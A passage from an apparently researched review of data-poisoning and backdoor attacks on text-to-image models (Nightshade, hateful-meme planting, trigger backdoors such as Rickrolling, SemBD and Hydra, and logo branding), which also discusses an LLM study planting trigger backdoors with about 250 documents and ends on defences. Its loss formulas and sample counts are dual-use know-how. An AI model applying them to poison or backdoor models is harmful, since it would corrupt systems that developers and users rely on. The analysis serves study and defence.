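| Up to 3 | 5 | 76% | 94% | 96% |
| 3 to 6 | 13 | 69% | 79% | 88% |
| 6 to 9 | 52 | 22% | 36% | 55% |
| Over 9 | 1,929 | 5% | 5% | 6% |

Clean models fail this classifier's check up to 8% of the time, so the last row shows no measurable effect. The poisoning affects about 18 close neighbours almost as strongly as the word itself, some 50 others more weakly, and nearly 2,000 not at all. When the poison captions were drawn from related words as well as the exact word, the rates for neighbours rose by up to about 11 percentage points.

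Poisoning a term can also damage related terms whose vectors are far from its own. Poisoning "fantasy art" damaged "dragon", which often occurs with it. It also spoiled images in the style of Michael Whelan, a fantasy artist, when the prompt gave only his name. In a larger test with 195 artists, 200 poison samples targeting an art style made at least 91% of images fail when the prompt named one of the style's artists but not the style itself. The model probably learned the artist and the style from overlapping pictures, so changing one changes the other.

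The effect crosses languages too. In *Why Do Non-English Languages Exhibit Higher Vulnerability to Data Poisoning Attacks*, a poster for the 2026 NDSS security symposium, Kakebayashi and Mori added mislabelled pictures with English captions to 100,000 clean images used to update the models. They then prompted the models in ten languages. On Stable Diffusion 2, all nine other languages were more vulnerable than English, the language of the poisoned captions. With 250 poisoned samples, the attack succeeded more than half the time in Indonesian and Japanese. On SDXL, Spanish and Portuguese were about as resistant as English, but Indonesian, Japanese and Turkish were again more vulnerable.

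The differences correlated with each language's linguistic distance from English (0.86, though from only a handful of languages). The amount of pretraining data in a language did not explain them. Kakebayashi and Mori trace the weakness to the text encoder. Both models use encoders trained mostly on English, which place an Indonesian or Japanese prompt far from the English prompt with the same meaning. The denoiser has therefore probably learned only a weak association between the foreign word and its image, which a small amount of poisoned data can override.

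They tested this explanation by training the text encoder on a million samples of each language before repeating the attack. With 100 poison samples, success dropped from 29.8% to 0.8% in Indonesian and from 24.9% to 1.2% in Japanese. Training only the denoiser on the same Indonesian data left success at 15.6%. This is good evidence that the encoder causes the problem, at least in these two models. A developer who uses a multilingual language model as the text encoder may not have the problem. The study used four pairs of objects and plain mislabelling, so how well Nightshade's altered photographs work across languages is still unknown.

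### What "100 samples" means

The figure of 100 is easy to misread as the number of pictures a stranger must put online to corrupt a commercial model. It is the number that reached the training data during an update of 100,000 images. (The main text of the Nightshade paper gives that size for the updates, while an appendix gives 50,000.)

An update this small contains few clean images of any one concept. At the rate found in LAION-Aesthetic, 100,000 random images would include about 104 related to dragons. One hundred poison samples targeting that concept would then make up about half of the dragon-related training data in the update, while being only 0.1% of the update as a whole.

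The images from pretraining still influence the model, but much less than the new ones. If all 986,000 earlier images per concept had kept their full influence, 100 poison samples could hardly have had an effect. The model's knowledge is stored in its weights, and further training can overwrite it with fewer images than it took to produce it.

Training from scratch is different because clean images counteract the poisoned ones throughout. Shan and colleagues gradually added clean images of a concept to their small model's training data and measured how many poisoned samples a 90% success rate required. The number rose in proportion, at about 2% of the clean images related to the concept. That is about 45 samples for the average concept, which has 2,260 related images. A concept with 600,000 related images would require about 12,000, if the rule extends that far. The next table applies the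 rule to some of the words they counted in the full set of 600 million.

| Word | Share of images, with related words | Related images | Poison samples at 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alien | 0.012% | 72,000 | 1,400 |
| Fantasy | 0.047% | 282,000 | 5,600 |
| Dragon | 0.104% | 624,000 | 12,500 |
| Face | 0.85% | 5.1 million | 102,000 |
| Portrait | 3.28% | 19.7 million | 394,000 |

These figures are extrapolated from a model trained on a million images, and nobody has tested them at full size. A larger model might learn from fewer samples, or the trend might change. The figures suggest that an attack on pretraining is feasible for a rare word and very demanding for a common one. Money alone would not be enough to overcome this difficulty. Carlini and colleagues estimated that $1,000 could buy control of about 200,000 images in LAION-400M. At the rate above, only about 200 of those would have captions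 related to dragons, unless the buyer picked the domains for their captions.

How the developer selects the data matters just as much. If an update draws 100,000 images at random from a collection of five billion, the attacker would need about five million poisoned images in the collection for 100 to be drawn. If the developer gathers only recent images on a narrow subject, a few hundred uploads might be enough. The headline figure is most realistic in this second case, which is closer to fine-tuning.

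### Number or share: a comparison with language models

A large study of language models seems to show the opposite. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents, in which a secret trigger phrase came before gibberish. The attack failed with 100 documents, but with 250, models of every size learned to produce gibberish after the trigger, although the largest had trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text.

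The same pattern held in other settings. Souly and colleagues continued training a 6.9-billion-parameter model so that it would switch from English to German after a trigger, and varied the share of poisoned data from 0.1% to 5%. The attack's success depended almost entirely on how many poisoned examples the model had seen. They also fine-tuned Llama 3.1, an open language model, to obey harmful requests only after a trigger. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference to that attack's success.

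Competition from clean examples is the most plausible reason Nightshade needs more poison as the clean data grows. The word "dog" comes with clean pictures of dogs, and a larger dataset contains more of them. A secret trigger, by contrast, hardly ever occurs in clean text, so adding clean text gives the model almost no examples of what should follow it. The logo experiments by Jang and colleagues are consistent with this explanation, since tying the logo to a phrase sharply reduced the amount of poison needed.

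The near-constant number is therefore a reason to worry about secret triggers, if image models behave like language models in this respect, but it is no reason to think that 250 pictures could change what an ordinary word produces in any image model. Souly and colleagues tested only a few simple behaviours and no image models. They found that further training on clean data gradually weakened the language-switching backdoor, and they did not test whether backdoors from pretraining survive the later safety training that a commercial model receives.

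### Many attacks at once

Attacks on different words can work in the same model without interfering with each other. When Shan and colleagues poisoned a model so that "dog" produced cats and "fantasy art" produced impressionism, a prompt with both terms produced an impressionist cat. As they poisoned more words, however, the model began to fail on words they had not attacked.

Poisoning 100 randomly chosen nouns in SDXL, with 100 samples for each noun, raised FID from 15.0 to 28.5 (lower is better). With 250 nouns poisoned, FID reached 39.6, worse than the 35.5 of an image generator from 2017, and the CLIP similarity between images and prompts fell from 0.33 to 0.24. With 500 nouns, FID was 47.4, close to the 49.4 of pure random noise. Even a prompt for a seashell, a word far in meaning from most others, no longer gave a recognisable picture.

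This attack is much larger than "100 samples" suggests. Poisoning 250 concepts at 100 samples each took 25,000 samples beside 100,000 clean images, so a fifth of the training data was poison. Attacks that degrade classifiers in general were already known to need about that share. Damaging the model trained from scratch took more concepts but a smaller share of poison. Poisoning 500 concepts raised its FID from 17.2 to 36.1, using 50,000 samples beside a million clean images, or about 5% of the training data.

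Ding and colleagues tried to explain the collapse. They treat cross-attention as a matching task between two maps, one of captions and one of images, with the training pairs as known matches. Their measure of how hard the matching is, called Alignment Difficulty, is

AD = w · (1/N) Σ_i D(x_i, y_i) + (1 − w) · (1/N²) Σ_i,k | D_img(x_i, x_k) − D_txt(y_i, y_k) |

- N is the number of training pairs, and x_i and y_i are the image and caption of pair i.
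- D is the distance between an image and its caption, computed from CLIP vectors and scaled to lie between 0 and 1.
- D_img and D_txt are the distances between two images and between two captions.
- w is the weight of the first part, which they set to 0.8.

The first part of AD grows when captions fit their images badly, and the second grows when similar images have dissimilar captions or dissimilar images have similar ones. If an attacker poisons one concept with 1% of the data, AD can rise by only about 0.008. The poisoned set is then hardly more difficult to learn than a clean one, so the model learns the false pairing as easily as the true ones. Contradictions accumulate as more concepts are poisoned. Under the simplifying assumption that clean concepts do not overlap, Ding and colleagues prove that an attacker can arrange the poison so that AD increases with the number of poisoned concepts.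 They also claim that, beyond some point, the network can only average incompatible pictures and draws something meaningless. This is a conjecture, but the attention maps of collapsed models do look like scattered noise, as one would expect if it were true.

To test the theory, they fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 50,000 images, with 40 poison samples per concept. They counted an image as correct if its CLIP similarity to the prompt exceeded a threshold that 90% of the clean model's images passed.

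| Poisoned concepts | Share of poison | Correct images, mislabelled pictures | Correct images, altered photographs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 100 | 8% | 65% | 73% |
| 250 | 20% | 43% | 62% |
| 500 | 40% | 36% | 57% |

Unpoisoned concepts were damaged about as much as the poisoned ones. Attacking rarer nouns did nearly the same damage to the rest of the vocabulary as attacking the 500 most frequent. AD rose with the damage for each kind of poison, but similar AD values did not correspond to the same damage across the two kinds. The altered photographs at 500 concepts gave an AD of 0.465 and 57% correct images, whereas the mislabelled pictures at 100 concepts gave an AD of 0.470 and 65% correct images. This is probably because the alterations that mislead the model's own encoder barely affect CLIP. Ding and colleagues also say that their theory cannot predict the point at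 which a given model collapses.

In these experiments, the number of poisoned concepts and the total amount of poison rise together, so it is hard to tell which causes the damage. The best evidence that the amount alone is not enough comes from a test on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny pictures in ten classes. Poisoning eight classes made about a third of the data false, but the model still drew the two clean classes correctly 87% of the time. With only ten labels, the network can apparently learn the false pairings without confusing everything else. Poisoning a single word in a large model with tens of thousands of samples would have been a more direct test.

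### A weapon for artists

Shan and colleagues presented Nightshade as a warning, but also released it as a free program for artists who object to the use of their work in training. They counted 250,000 downloads in the first five days. In their view, artists have less power than developers. Artists can join opt-out lists or put instructions for web crawlers on their sites, but a developer can ignore both, and the artist usually has no way to find out. If some pictures on the web damage any model that trains on them, they argue, taking pictures without permission becomes riskier and paying for a licence more attractive. Glaze, the group's earlier tool, hinders someone who fine-tunes a model on a few pictures by one artist, while Nightshade targets the base model that everyone uses.

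People other than artists can also misuse the tool. Keegan (2023), in *Meet Nightshade*, an interview with Shan for the news site The Markup, raised the case of a car maker that poisons "luxury car" so that models draw its own brand. Shan compared this to copy protection, which companies have also misused, and said that some collateral damage was worth it because artists have so little power. That judgement puts artists' interests first, and people who use an affected model for harmless purposes may well disagree. The method also doesn't restrict the target image, which could be a harmful picture as easily as a picture of a cat.

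Another objection is that the tool comes too late for pictures that developers have already collected. Shan agreed but told Keegan that developers cannot rely on pictures from 2023 forever and will have to collect new ones. This reply is fair and fits the experiments, in which about 100 samples in an update were enough to corrupt a word that a model had already learned.

Developers could also filter the poisoned pictures out. Shan answered that the artist wins in that case too, because the picture stays out of the training data, and the paper by Shan and colleagues likewise describes a detected sample as a working "do-not-train" label. But this holds only if the developer discards the picture. *LightShed*, a trained network described in *Interpreting Structured Perturbations in Image Protection Methods for Diffusion Models* (2025), estimates the change Nightshade or Glaze has made to a picture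 and subtracts it. A developer with a reliable tool of this kind could clean the picture and train on it, and the artist would have gained nothing.

A developer might be able to protect a model without finding the poisoned images. *Enhancing Variational Autoencoders with Smooth Robust Latent Encoding* (2025) tested an image encoder trained to react less to small changes in its input. In fine-tuning on 10,000 images, a model with the standard encoder was easy to attack even with a low share of Nightshade samples, while the model with the smoothed encoder resisted the attack. The test confirms, outside the Chicago laboratory, that Nightshade works on an unprotected model, and it indicates that a developer can weaken the attack by changing one component. However, the experiment was small, and an attacker who knew about the new encoder could try to design the alterations for it.

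One artist's portfolio is unlikely to change a model trained on hundreds of millions of images, so the deterrent depends on many people acting together. By the 2% rule, poisoning "fantasy" would take about 5,600 pictures, a small number for a community of this size. But the attack gets its strength from consistency, so the artists would probably have to agree on both the word to poison and the wrong image it should produce. Shan and colleagues suggest that companies could coordinate in this way on terms such as "mermaid".

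Causing general collapse takes less agreement among contributors but far more pictures. Poisoning 5% of the data badly damaged the small model trained from scratch. In a dataset of 600 million images, that share would be about 30 million, or 120 pictures from each of 250,000 people if the developer collected every one and removed none. That is conceivable, but it is unknown whether the same share would break a model trained on that many images. A more realistic effect is higher costs, since a developer who suspects poison has to pay to check the data, clean it or return to an older version of the model. Shan and colleagues report talks with companies that want to use Nightshade on their own material, but no case of a developer that stopped collecting artists' work because of it.

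## Planting harmful images behind harmless prompts or hidden triggers

In the Nightshade experiments, a user who asked for a dog got a cat, but an attacker can plant a much more harmful image instead. How long the attack stays hidden depends largely on the cue that produces that image. If an ordinary prompt is enough, any user may see the image, but so may the developer who tests the model before release. A secret trigger hides the image from anyone who doesn't know the trigger. Some attacks use no cue, and the planted content appears at random in images for all kinds of prompts.

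### A hateful meme for "a photo of a cat"

In *On the Proactive Generation of Unsafe Images From Text-To-Image Models* (2023, revised 2025), Wu, Yu and colleagues trained Stable Diffusion 2 to draw hateful memes when a user types "a photo of a cat". They chose memes because the people a meme insults will recognise it, while many others see only a cartoon and most safety filters don't flag it. The Stable Diffusion safety filter classifies Pepe the Frog, one of the four memes in the study, as safe. Another classifier was more than 90% accurate on unsafe images in general but classified only 44% of hateful memes correctly. A real attacker would pick a prompt that members of the targeted group are likely to type, but Wu and colleagues used "cat" and "dog" to limit misuse.

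For each meme, they collected close variants from images posted on the forum 4chan and gave all of them the same caption. They fine-tuned the model on 5, 10, 20 or 50 of these pictures and nothing else, going through the set 40 times. They then generated 100 images for each test prompt and measured how close these came to the meme:

S = (1/m) Σ_k cos( E(x_k), E(x_meme) )

Here x_k is the k-th generated image, m is the number of images, and E is the image encoder of BLIP, a model that maps images and texts to vectors much as CLIP does.

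With 20 samples, the generated images closely resembled the meme in all cases, and five samples were enough in some. For the Happy Merchant, an antisemitic caricature, the score reached 77% after five samples and peaked at 81%. For Pepe the Frog, the score was only 53% after five samples, when some images still showed real cats and others showed cartoon-style cats.

These percentages measure how similar pictures are, not how often the attack succeeds. Unrelated pictures also score well above zero. The clean model's cats and trucks scored 60% against each other, so a score of 53% is weak evidence that the model learned the meme. Wu and colleagues set no threshold for success, and they judged 20 samples to be enough partly by looking at the pictures. No outside raters or members of the insulted groups judged the results.

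Wu and colleagues assumed that the attacker runs the fine-tuning, either as a contractor or as someone who uploads a finished model for others to use, so their 20 samples are not directly comparable to Nightshade's 100. The poison was all of the training data in their basic attack and nearly all of it in a later variant, whereas Nightshade's 100 samples made up about 0.1% of an update. The model in the meme experiment was trained on every poisoned picture 40 times, and on no correctly captioned cats that could have counteracted them. Someone who can only put pictures on the web has none of these advantages, so the study can't be used to estimate how many uploads a web attack would take.

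The planted effect did not depend on the prompt's exact wording. "An image of" and "a picture of" worked as well as "a photo of", with scores between 80% and 82%, and three versions of Stable Diffusion gave similar results. Wu and colleagues also made a model draw nudity for the cat prompt, but they showed only sample pictures and did not report how often this happened. All the planted prompts named a single thing, and the study did not test longer prompts that combine several things, as real users often write.

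### How the memes spread to other prompts

The memes were easy to plant but harder to hide. A model poisoned to draw a meme for "cat" also drew features of it for "dog", and even for "airplane" and "truck". Wu and colleagues measured the general damage by generating 2,000 images from the captions in MSCOCO, a standard collection of everyday photographs. With 20 poisoned samples of the Happy Merchant, FID rose from 40.4 to 91.9. (Small test sets raise FID, so 40.4 does not mean that the clean model was poor.) The damage grew with the number of poisoned samples. In one example, FID was 46.8 after five samples and 160.3 after 50. A company that tried a few dozen ordinary prompts before launching its service would probably notice the problem.

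Wu and colleagues traced the spread to how similar the model's images of two concepts are. They measured this by generating 100 images for each of two prompts with the clean model and averaging the similarity over all pairs of images. The more similar another prompt's concept was to the poisoned one, the more closely its images resembled the meme after poisoning. This held whether the poisoned word was "cat" or "dog", but the comparison covered just four concepts, so it is only evidence of a tendency.

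Nightshade left words far from the poisoned one unharmed, but here the meme also appeared in images of trucks and aeroplanes. The make-up of the training data probably explains much of the difference. Nothing in the set showed the model what a truck should look like, and every picture contained the meme, so the model could lower its loss by drawing the meme for any prompt. Every poisoned caption and test prompt also contained the words "a photo of a", which may have helped the meme spread to other prompts. This shared wording can hardly be the whole explanation, because FID also rose on the MSCOCO captions, whose wording varies.

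A stealthier variant of the attack reduced the spread to other prompts. It cut the FID for the Happy Merchant to 49.4, and the prompts for dogs, trucks and aeroplanes produced ordinary pictures again. For the other three memes, FID ended within about two points of the clean model. This concealment slightly weakened the meme on the poisoned prompt. Wu and colleagues admit that nobody can check every prompt, and some spread may remain for prompts they did not test.

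Using fewer poisoned samples also limits the damage. The attacker needs fewer samples if the chosen prompt already describes something that looks like the meme. With five samples of Pepe the Frog, a well-matched prompt scored 85%, compared with 49% for "dog". But the attacker can then no longer choose the prompt freely, and the intended victims may not type the prompts that suit the meme.

### Secret triggers planted by whoever trains the model

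If a harmful image appears only in response to a secret trigger, testers are unlikely to find it by typing everyday prompts. But in their review of earlier attacks, Jang and colleagues point out that most of these backdoors require control of the model's weights or of how it generates images. BadDiffusion (Chou, Chen and Ho, 2023), an early example, places the trigger in the noise from which generation starts, as does TrojDiff. Such a trigger is of little use against a service whose users supply only text.

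"Rickrolling the Artist", by Struppek, Hintersdorf and Kersting (2023), moved the trigger into the prompt. The attack alters the text encoder and leaves the denoiser alone. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Awakening the Hydra*, give its central training loss as

L = ‖h(p_trigger) − h(c_target)‖²,

where h is the text encoder, p_trigger is a prompt that contains the trigger, and c_target is the text that describes what the attacker wants. Minimising this loss gives the two texts nearly the same vectors. The denoiser then receives the attacker's description in place of the user's and draws it faithfully. A further part of the training keeps the vectors of ordinary prompts close to their old values, so that the model seems normal.

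The attacker trains this encoder on captions alone, so the attack uses no poisoned images that could be counted and compared with Nightshade's. Anyone who installs the altered encoder in an otherwise clean model also installs the backdoor. This matters because developers often reuse an existing encoder and freeze it, as in several of the models described earlier.

EvilEdit, another attack that Wang and colleagues describe, requires no training or images. The attacker computes new weights for the matrices that turn text into keys and values in the cross-attention layers, so that the trigger has the same effect there as the target. PoisonLoRA edited the same layers to hide sexual and bloody content in add-ons.

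### Triggers planted through data alone

An attacker who can't change a model's weights has to make the victim's own training create the backdoor. SilentBadDiffusion, which Haonan Wang and colleagues introduced in *The Stronger the Diffusion Model, the Easier the Backdoor* (2024), does this for copyrighted images without altering the victim's training procedure. According to Jang and colleagues, the attack spreads segments of a copyrighted image across many training samples, and a particular prompt later makes the model reproduce the whole image.

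When an attacker spreads fragments of a picture across training samples, no sample has to contain the whole picture. A reviewer who compares each training image with a copyrighted original may see only a small overlap. The captions won't look strange either if each accurately describes its fragment. The trigger is a prompt that brings the fragments together, and every phrase in it may be ordinary.

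The main finding, stated in the title, is that stronger diffusion models are easier to backdoor in this way. The attack's design suggests a reason. It works only if the model learns each fragment in detail from few examples, connects it to its description, and then arranges all the fragments correctly in one image when a long prompt includes them together. A weak model will lose details or omit fragments. Developers work hard to improve the abilities the attack needs because users want models that follow long prompts. If this explanation is right, improving models will not remove the weakness, and a developer could not remove the relevant ability without making the product worse. The explanation applies to attacks that rely on composition, though, and we can infer little from it about attacks that merely attach a wrong picture to a word.

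The target here was a copyrighted picture. A harmful image might also consist of parts that look harmless separately, which would make the attack hard to detect by checking each training image alone. But the copyright experiments do not show that this would work for violent or sexual images.

### Triggers made of ordinary words and meanings

Early triggers were often easy to detect. In "Rickrolling the Artist", a trigger could be a letter replaced by a look-alike from another alphabet. Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Practical, Generalizable and Robust Backdoor Attacks on Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, object that users rarely type such characters and that simple software can find them. They also note that one earlier attack succeeded 85% of the time only by poisoning 5% of the data, which is hard to do in a dataset of millions or billions of images.

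Dai and colleagues' own attack uses everyday words in natural phrases as triggers. The model has already seen many correct pictures for such words, so they alter the target pictures slightly to make CLIP place them closer to the text of the poisoned prompt, then train the model on the altered pictures. They report a success rate above 90% with ten samples and little loss of quality on other prompts. The targets in their illustrations include a plain colour and a chessboard. As with the memes, the sample count does not apply to poisoning through the web. An everyday trigger also brings back the attacker's earlier problem, since a user or tester may type it by chance.

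A trigger can also be a meaning that users can express in many different words. Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic-level Backdoor Attack against Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, a different group from the one behind PoisonLoRA, tied the backdoor to a whole scene, defined by who does what to whom and where. Their method, SemBD, edits the same cross-attention matrices as EvilEdit. In simplified form, it minimises

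L = Σ_i ‖W c_i − W₀ c_target‖² + λ Σ_j ‖W c_j − W₀ c_j‖²

- W is the matrix that the attacker is changing and W₀ is its original version.
- c_i is the text encoder's output for the i-th way of describing the trigger scene.
- c_target is the output for the prompt whose image the attacker wants.
- c_j is the output for the j-th fragment of a trigger description, such as the scene without its setting.
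- λ sets how strongly the method protects these fragments.

The first sum makes every description of the scene act like the target prompt. The second keeps incomplete descriptions working as before. Chen and colleagues used 11 descriptions to plant the backdoor and tested it with 100 new ones written by a language model, all of which triggered it. The text encoder gives similar vectors to sentences with similar meanings, so an edit that works for the 11 descriptions also works for others like them. A defender who tests suspicious words one at a time would miss the backdoor, because no single word triggers it.

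Without the second sum, incomplete descriptions set off the backdoor 78% of the time on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 81% on SDXL. At the recommended λ of 0.5, these rates fell to 3% and 6%. New prompts that left out one element of the scene set it off more often. On SDXL, 38% of prompts without the subject and 30% of those without the setting produced the planted image. Unrelated prompts never produced it. A user who describes a similar scene could therefore set off the backdoor by accident, although a tester who doesn't know the scene is unlikely to try anything close to it. The attacker has to edit the weights, so this result does not show that poisoned data alone could create such a trigger.

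### Several backdoors in one model

People who download an open model often retrain it and publish the result, which others may then build on. A popular model could therefore collect backdoors from several attackers who know nothing of each other. These attacks might ruin each other and the model, since Ding and colleagues found that poisoning hundreds of words at once makes a model collapse.

Wang and colleagues simulated this with eight attackers who planted between 50 and 500 pairs in Stable Diffusion 1.5. Each pair has a source, such as sunglasses, and a target, such as a sandwich. The word "sunglasses" should produce a sandwich when the attacker's trigger accompanies it, and sunglasses otherwise. Their method, Hydra, first searches for rare trigger words that already lie near their targets in the text encoder's space and far from the other pairs. It then trains the encoder to keep the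 pairs apart, and trains the denoiser on a mix of triggered and ordinary examples.

The table shows human judgements for the version that used LAION images. "Success" is the share of triggered prompts that produced the target, and "clean accuracy" is the share of ordinary prompts that produced a matching image.

| Attack | Success, 50 pairs | Success, 500 pairs | Clean accuracy, 50 pairs | Clean accuracy, 500 pairs |
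|---|---|---|---|---|
| EvilEdit | 78% | 26% | 60% | 22% |
| Rickrolling the Artist | 74% | 63% | 91% | 81% |
| Nightshade | 82% | 87% | 83% | 59% |
| Hydra | 99% | 98% | 98% | 97% |

The older attacks interfered with each other or with ordinary prompts, and EvilEdit nearly destroyed the model. Hydra's 500 backdoors did little visible harm, raising FID only from 18.7 to 20.1. A model can therefore learn hundreds of false associations without the collapse that Ding and colleagues observed. Their poison contradicted the meanings the model had learned for ordinary words, whereas a separate trigger lets the model keep those meanings alongside the new ones. EvilEdit's failure shows that the attacker must also keep the pairs from interfering with one another.

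All eight attackers in this test used the same method, which real attackers are unlikely to do. In a second test, Wang and colleagues planted Hydra's backdoors first and then applied five other attacks to the same model. Hydra's success rate fell from 99% to 89%, so the later tampering weakened the backdoors without removing them.

The exact figures may be unreliable. People judged only 100 images per model, with one annotator for each image. On pictures from ImageNet, a large collection sorted by category, Hydra's clean accuracy was 63% with 50 pairs and 92% with 500. Adding backdoors should not improve accuracy, so something else must have affected that comparison. The study supports the claim that a published model can hold many backdoors. But all of these attackers had full control over the weights, so the study doesn't show that strangers could plant hundreds of backdoors through web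 images.

### Damage that appears without the trigger

A backdoor can be noticeable even when nobody types the trigger. Chen and Zhu (2026), in *When Backdoors Go Beyond Triggers*, used the method from "Rickrolling the Artist" to link a secret trigger to black-and-white photographs. The attack damaged the model's ability to produce that same style from ordinary prompts, so a user who asked for a black-and-white photo of a cat without the trigger got a colour picture.

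To measure this, they compared the text encoder before and after the attack. For each prompt x they computed

drift(x) = 1 − cos( f_clean(x), f_backdoored(x) ),

where f is the encoder's output. The drift is zero if the attack left the direction of the prompt's vector unchanged. They tested 120 prompts that asked for the target style in various words and 120 matched prompts that asked only for a photo or an image. None contained the trigger. On average, prompts for black-and-white pictures drifted 9.4 times as far as the neutral ones. For a backdoor linked to blurry pictures the ratio was 3.2, and for one linked to dogs it was 1.5.

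Chen and Zhu explain the damage by the attacker's need for the encoder to move triggered prompts to the target's position while leaving everything else where it was. The target itself hardly moves, but the region around it has to distort to fit the triggered prompts. Consistent with this explanation, they found that small changes of wording near the target produced unusually large changes in the drift, mostly along a few directions. The explanation also fits the difference between styles and objects if, as they suggest, prompts for a style are spread over a wider region than prompts for one kind of object.

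The damage was visible in the images too, at least for styles. The CLIP similarity between prompt and image fell by as much as 0.10, about a third, for some black-and-white prompts, but barely changed for neutral prompts. Struppek and colleagues had reported only a small drop, from about 0.30 to 0.28, but they averaged over all sorts of prompts, very few of which asked for the damaged style. The dog backdoor produced no significant difference between prompts about dogs and other prompts (p = 0.83). Chen and Zhu argue that it still did serious harm to the worst-affected prompts, but their numbers hardly support this. Among the worst 5%, the loss was at least 0.026 for dog prompts and 0.023 for others, and among the worst 1% it was larger for the others.

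They found a similar effect when they used 100 openly mislabelled pictures to repeat the attack that makes prompts for dogs produce cats. Prompts about cats, which the attack had not targeted, also matched their images less well afterwards. A user of a poisoned model may therefore notice problems with the substituted concept as well as the poisoned word.

This damage makes an attack harder to hide, but it helps a defender less than the spread of the memes, which almost any prompt could reveal. To find this damage, a tester has to ask for something close to the target, which only the attacker knows. The amount of damage also depends on the method. Chen and Zhu found hardly any when the attacker trained only the vector of one new word and left the rest of the encoder unchanged. They did not test backdoors in the denoiser.

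### A pattern that appears for any prompt

Jang and colleagues' Silent Branding Attack, which adds a logo to images without any cue, works because the training captions never mention the logo. If the captions named the logo in the images that contain it, the network would learn to associate the logo with that word and leave it out when the word is missing. When no caption mentions the logo, no word distinguishes the images that have it from those that don't, so the network can only learn how often the logo occurs.

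An ideal network reproduces the proportions in its training data. If a share q of the images contains the logo, whatever their captions describe, then

P(logo | prompt) = q for every prompt.

The same thing happens by accident when people fine-tune a model on a few photographs. If the photos all share a background, it may appear in new pictures even though nobody asked for it. A similar effect may have helped the hateful memes spread, because every image in that training set contained one.

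Jang and colleagues fine-tuned SDXL on two datasets, one with 3,000 varied images and the other with 78 tarot cards of the kind people use to teach a model a style. They generated 100 images per test and averaged the results over eight invented logos.

| Poisoned share of the training images | Logo appears, varied images | Logo appears, tarot cards |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 10.5% | 14.3% |
| 50% | 25.6% | 21.3% |
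| 100% | 45.0% | 39.7% |

The model drew the logo about half as often as the ideal network would. Small logos are hard to reproduce, and the test counted only those that a detector could match to the original, so the figures may leave out some failed attempts. The model had also never seen the logo in pretraining, and the training that followed may have been too short to overcome that. In the varied set, the first logo appeared after an average of 28 passes through the data when 25% of the images were poisoned, and after about 10 when all of them were.

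The formula also explains why the attack needed so much less poisoned data with a cue. When only the poisoned captions contained the phrase about image quality, q was 100% for prompts with that phrase, so poisoning 5% of the dataset worked as well as poisoning all of it without a cue. When the researchers put the logo only in pictures of backpacks, again poisoning 5% of the dataset, it appeared in 48.5% of the generated images. At 1%, the logo appeared in fewer than 10% of the images in both versions, so an attack with a cue still needs a reasonable number of poisoned samples.

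In the first of two human evaluations, participants played the part of someone choosing training images. They decided which pictures to keep from a mix of 25 poisoned images and 25 originals, knowing that some might be manipulated. They rejected few of the poisoned images as manipulated, but easily spotted logos that were pasted on at random. The attack software looks for places where a logo fits naturally and adapts it to the picture's style. Jang and colleagues made this test somewhat easier for the attack by favoring busy images and dropping those where the logo stood out, such as snowfields.

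The second evaluation checked the detector used to measure the success rates. People looked at generated images that the detector had counted as successes and found the logo in 85% of them. If that rate holds for the whole test, the 45% success rate for fully poisoned data means that a person would find the logo in about 38% of images, plus any that the detector missed.

A poisoned model can pass the logo on to other models through the images it generates. Jang and colleagues fine-tuned a clean model on a poisoned model's images, without selecting among them, and the clean model then drew the logo too. When half of the images contained the logo, the second model behaved much as if it had been trained on a dataset with 50% poison. The attack can therefore affect a developer who has had no contact with the attacker and has never heard of the original dataset.

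Jang and colleagues warn that someone could embed hate symbols in the same way, but they tested only logos. The nearest evidence comes from the meme experiments, in which a model learned hateful pictures from a few samples and drew parts of them for unrelated prompts. Those memes filled the whole image, though, and the attacker controlled the training, so the experiments don't show that a small symbol on a wall or a backpack would go unnoticed in a shared dataset. A well-known hate symbol might well be harder to hide than a logo, because many reviewers would recognise it at once. The people who reviewed the poisoned pictures had never seen the invented logos and had no reason to react to them.

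## Finding poisoned data and repairing a poisoned model

A developer can look for poisoned data before training, limit what the model learns from it during training, or test and repair the finished model. Filtering the data before training is the most attractive option, because Shan and colleagues think that once a model has learned from poisoned data, its developer can do little except go back to an older version.

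### Filters that judge each picture and caption

Shan and colleagues tested five defences against Nightshade, their own attack, which hides the features of one object in a photograph of another. They made 300 poison samples for each concept and assumed the developer knew how the attack worked. For filters that scored each sample, they reported how much poison the filter caught while wrongly flagging 10% of clean samples.

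| Defence | Poison caught | Fall in attack success |
|---|---|---|
| Caption match, against plain mislabelled pictures | 89% | not reported |
| Caption match, against Nightshade | 47% | under 4 points |
| Training loss, against Nightshade | 47% | under 5 points |
| Gradients, against Nightshade | under 32% | not reported |
| New captions for all pictures, against Nightshade | flags nothing | under 6 points |

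A caption-match filter discards the image-caption pairs that CLIP or a similar model scores lowest. It catches most plain mislabelling, but CLIP still scores an altered photograph of a dog as a good match for a dog caption. Shan and colleagues attribute this to a difference in training. A matching model learns to pair pictures with texts, so it relies on broad features, whereas a diffusion model's image encoder learns to rebuild pictures and relies more on fine detail. Nightshade's alterations target the encoder and barely affect the matching model. A developer might be able to detect them by building a matching model that shares the encoder's weakness, but Shan and colleagues left this for later work.

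To filter by training loss, the developer runs a clean, already trained model on every pair and discards those with the largest errors. Nightshade's samples should stand out, since poison tends to have a high loss. But many harmless web pairs also have a high loss, because the picture is unusual or the caption is poor. Discarding them all would remove rare examples that the model needs in order to draw unusual things.

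A gradient filter screens samples by how each would change the model's weights. Shan and colleagues computed these changes for a dataset with 1% poison, then flagged outliers with a one-class support vector machine, a standard method for finding them. This caught less than a third of the poison.

Replacing the captions removes the text the attacker wrote. The researchers recaptioned every picture with BLIP and trained on the new pairs. But BLIP usually recognised the dog in the altered photograph and wrote a caption about a dog, which recreated the pair the attacker wanted. New captions should work better against plain mislabelling.

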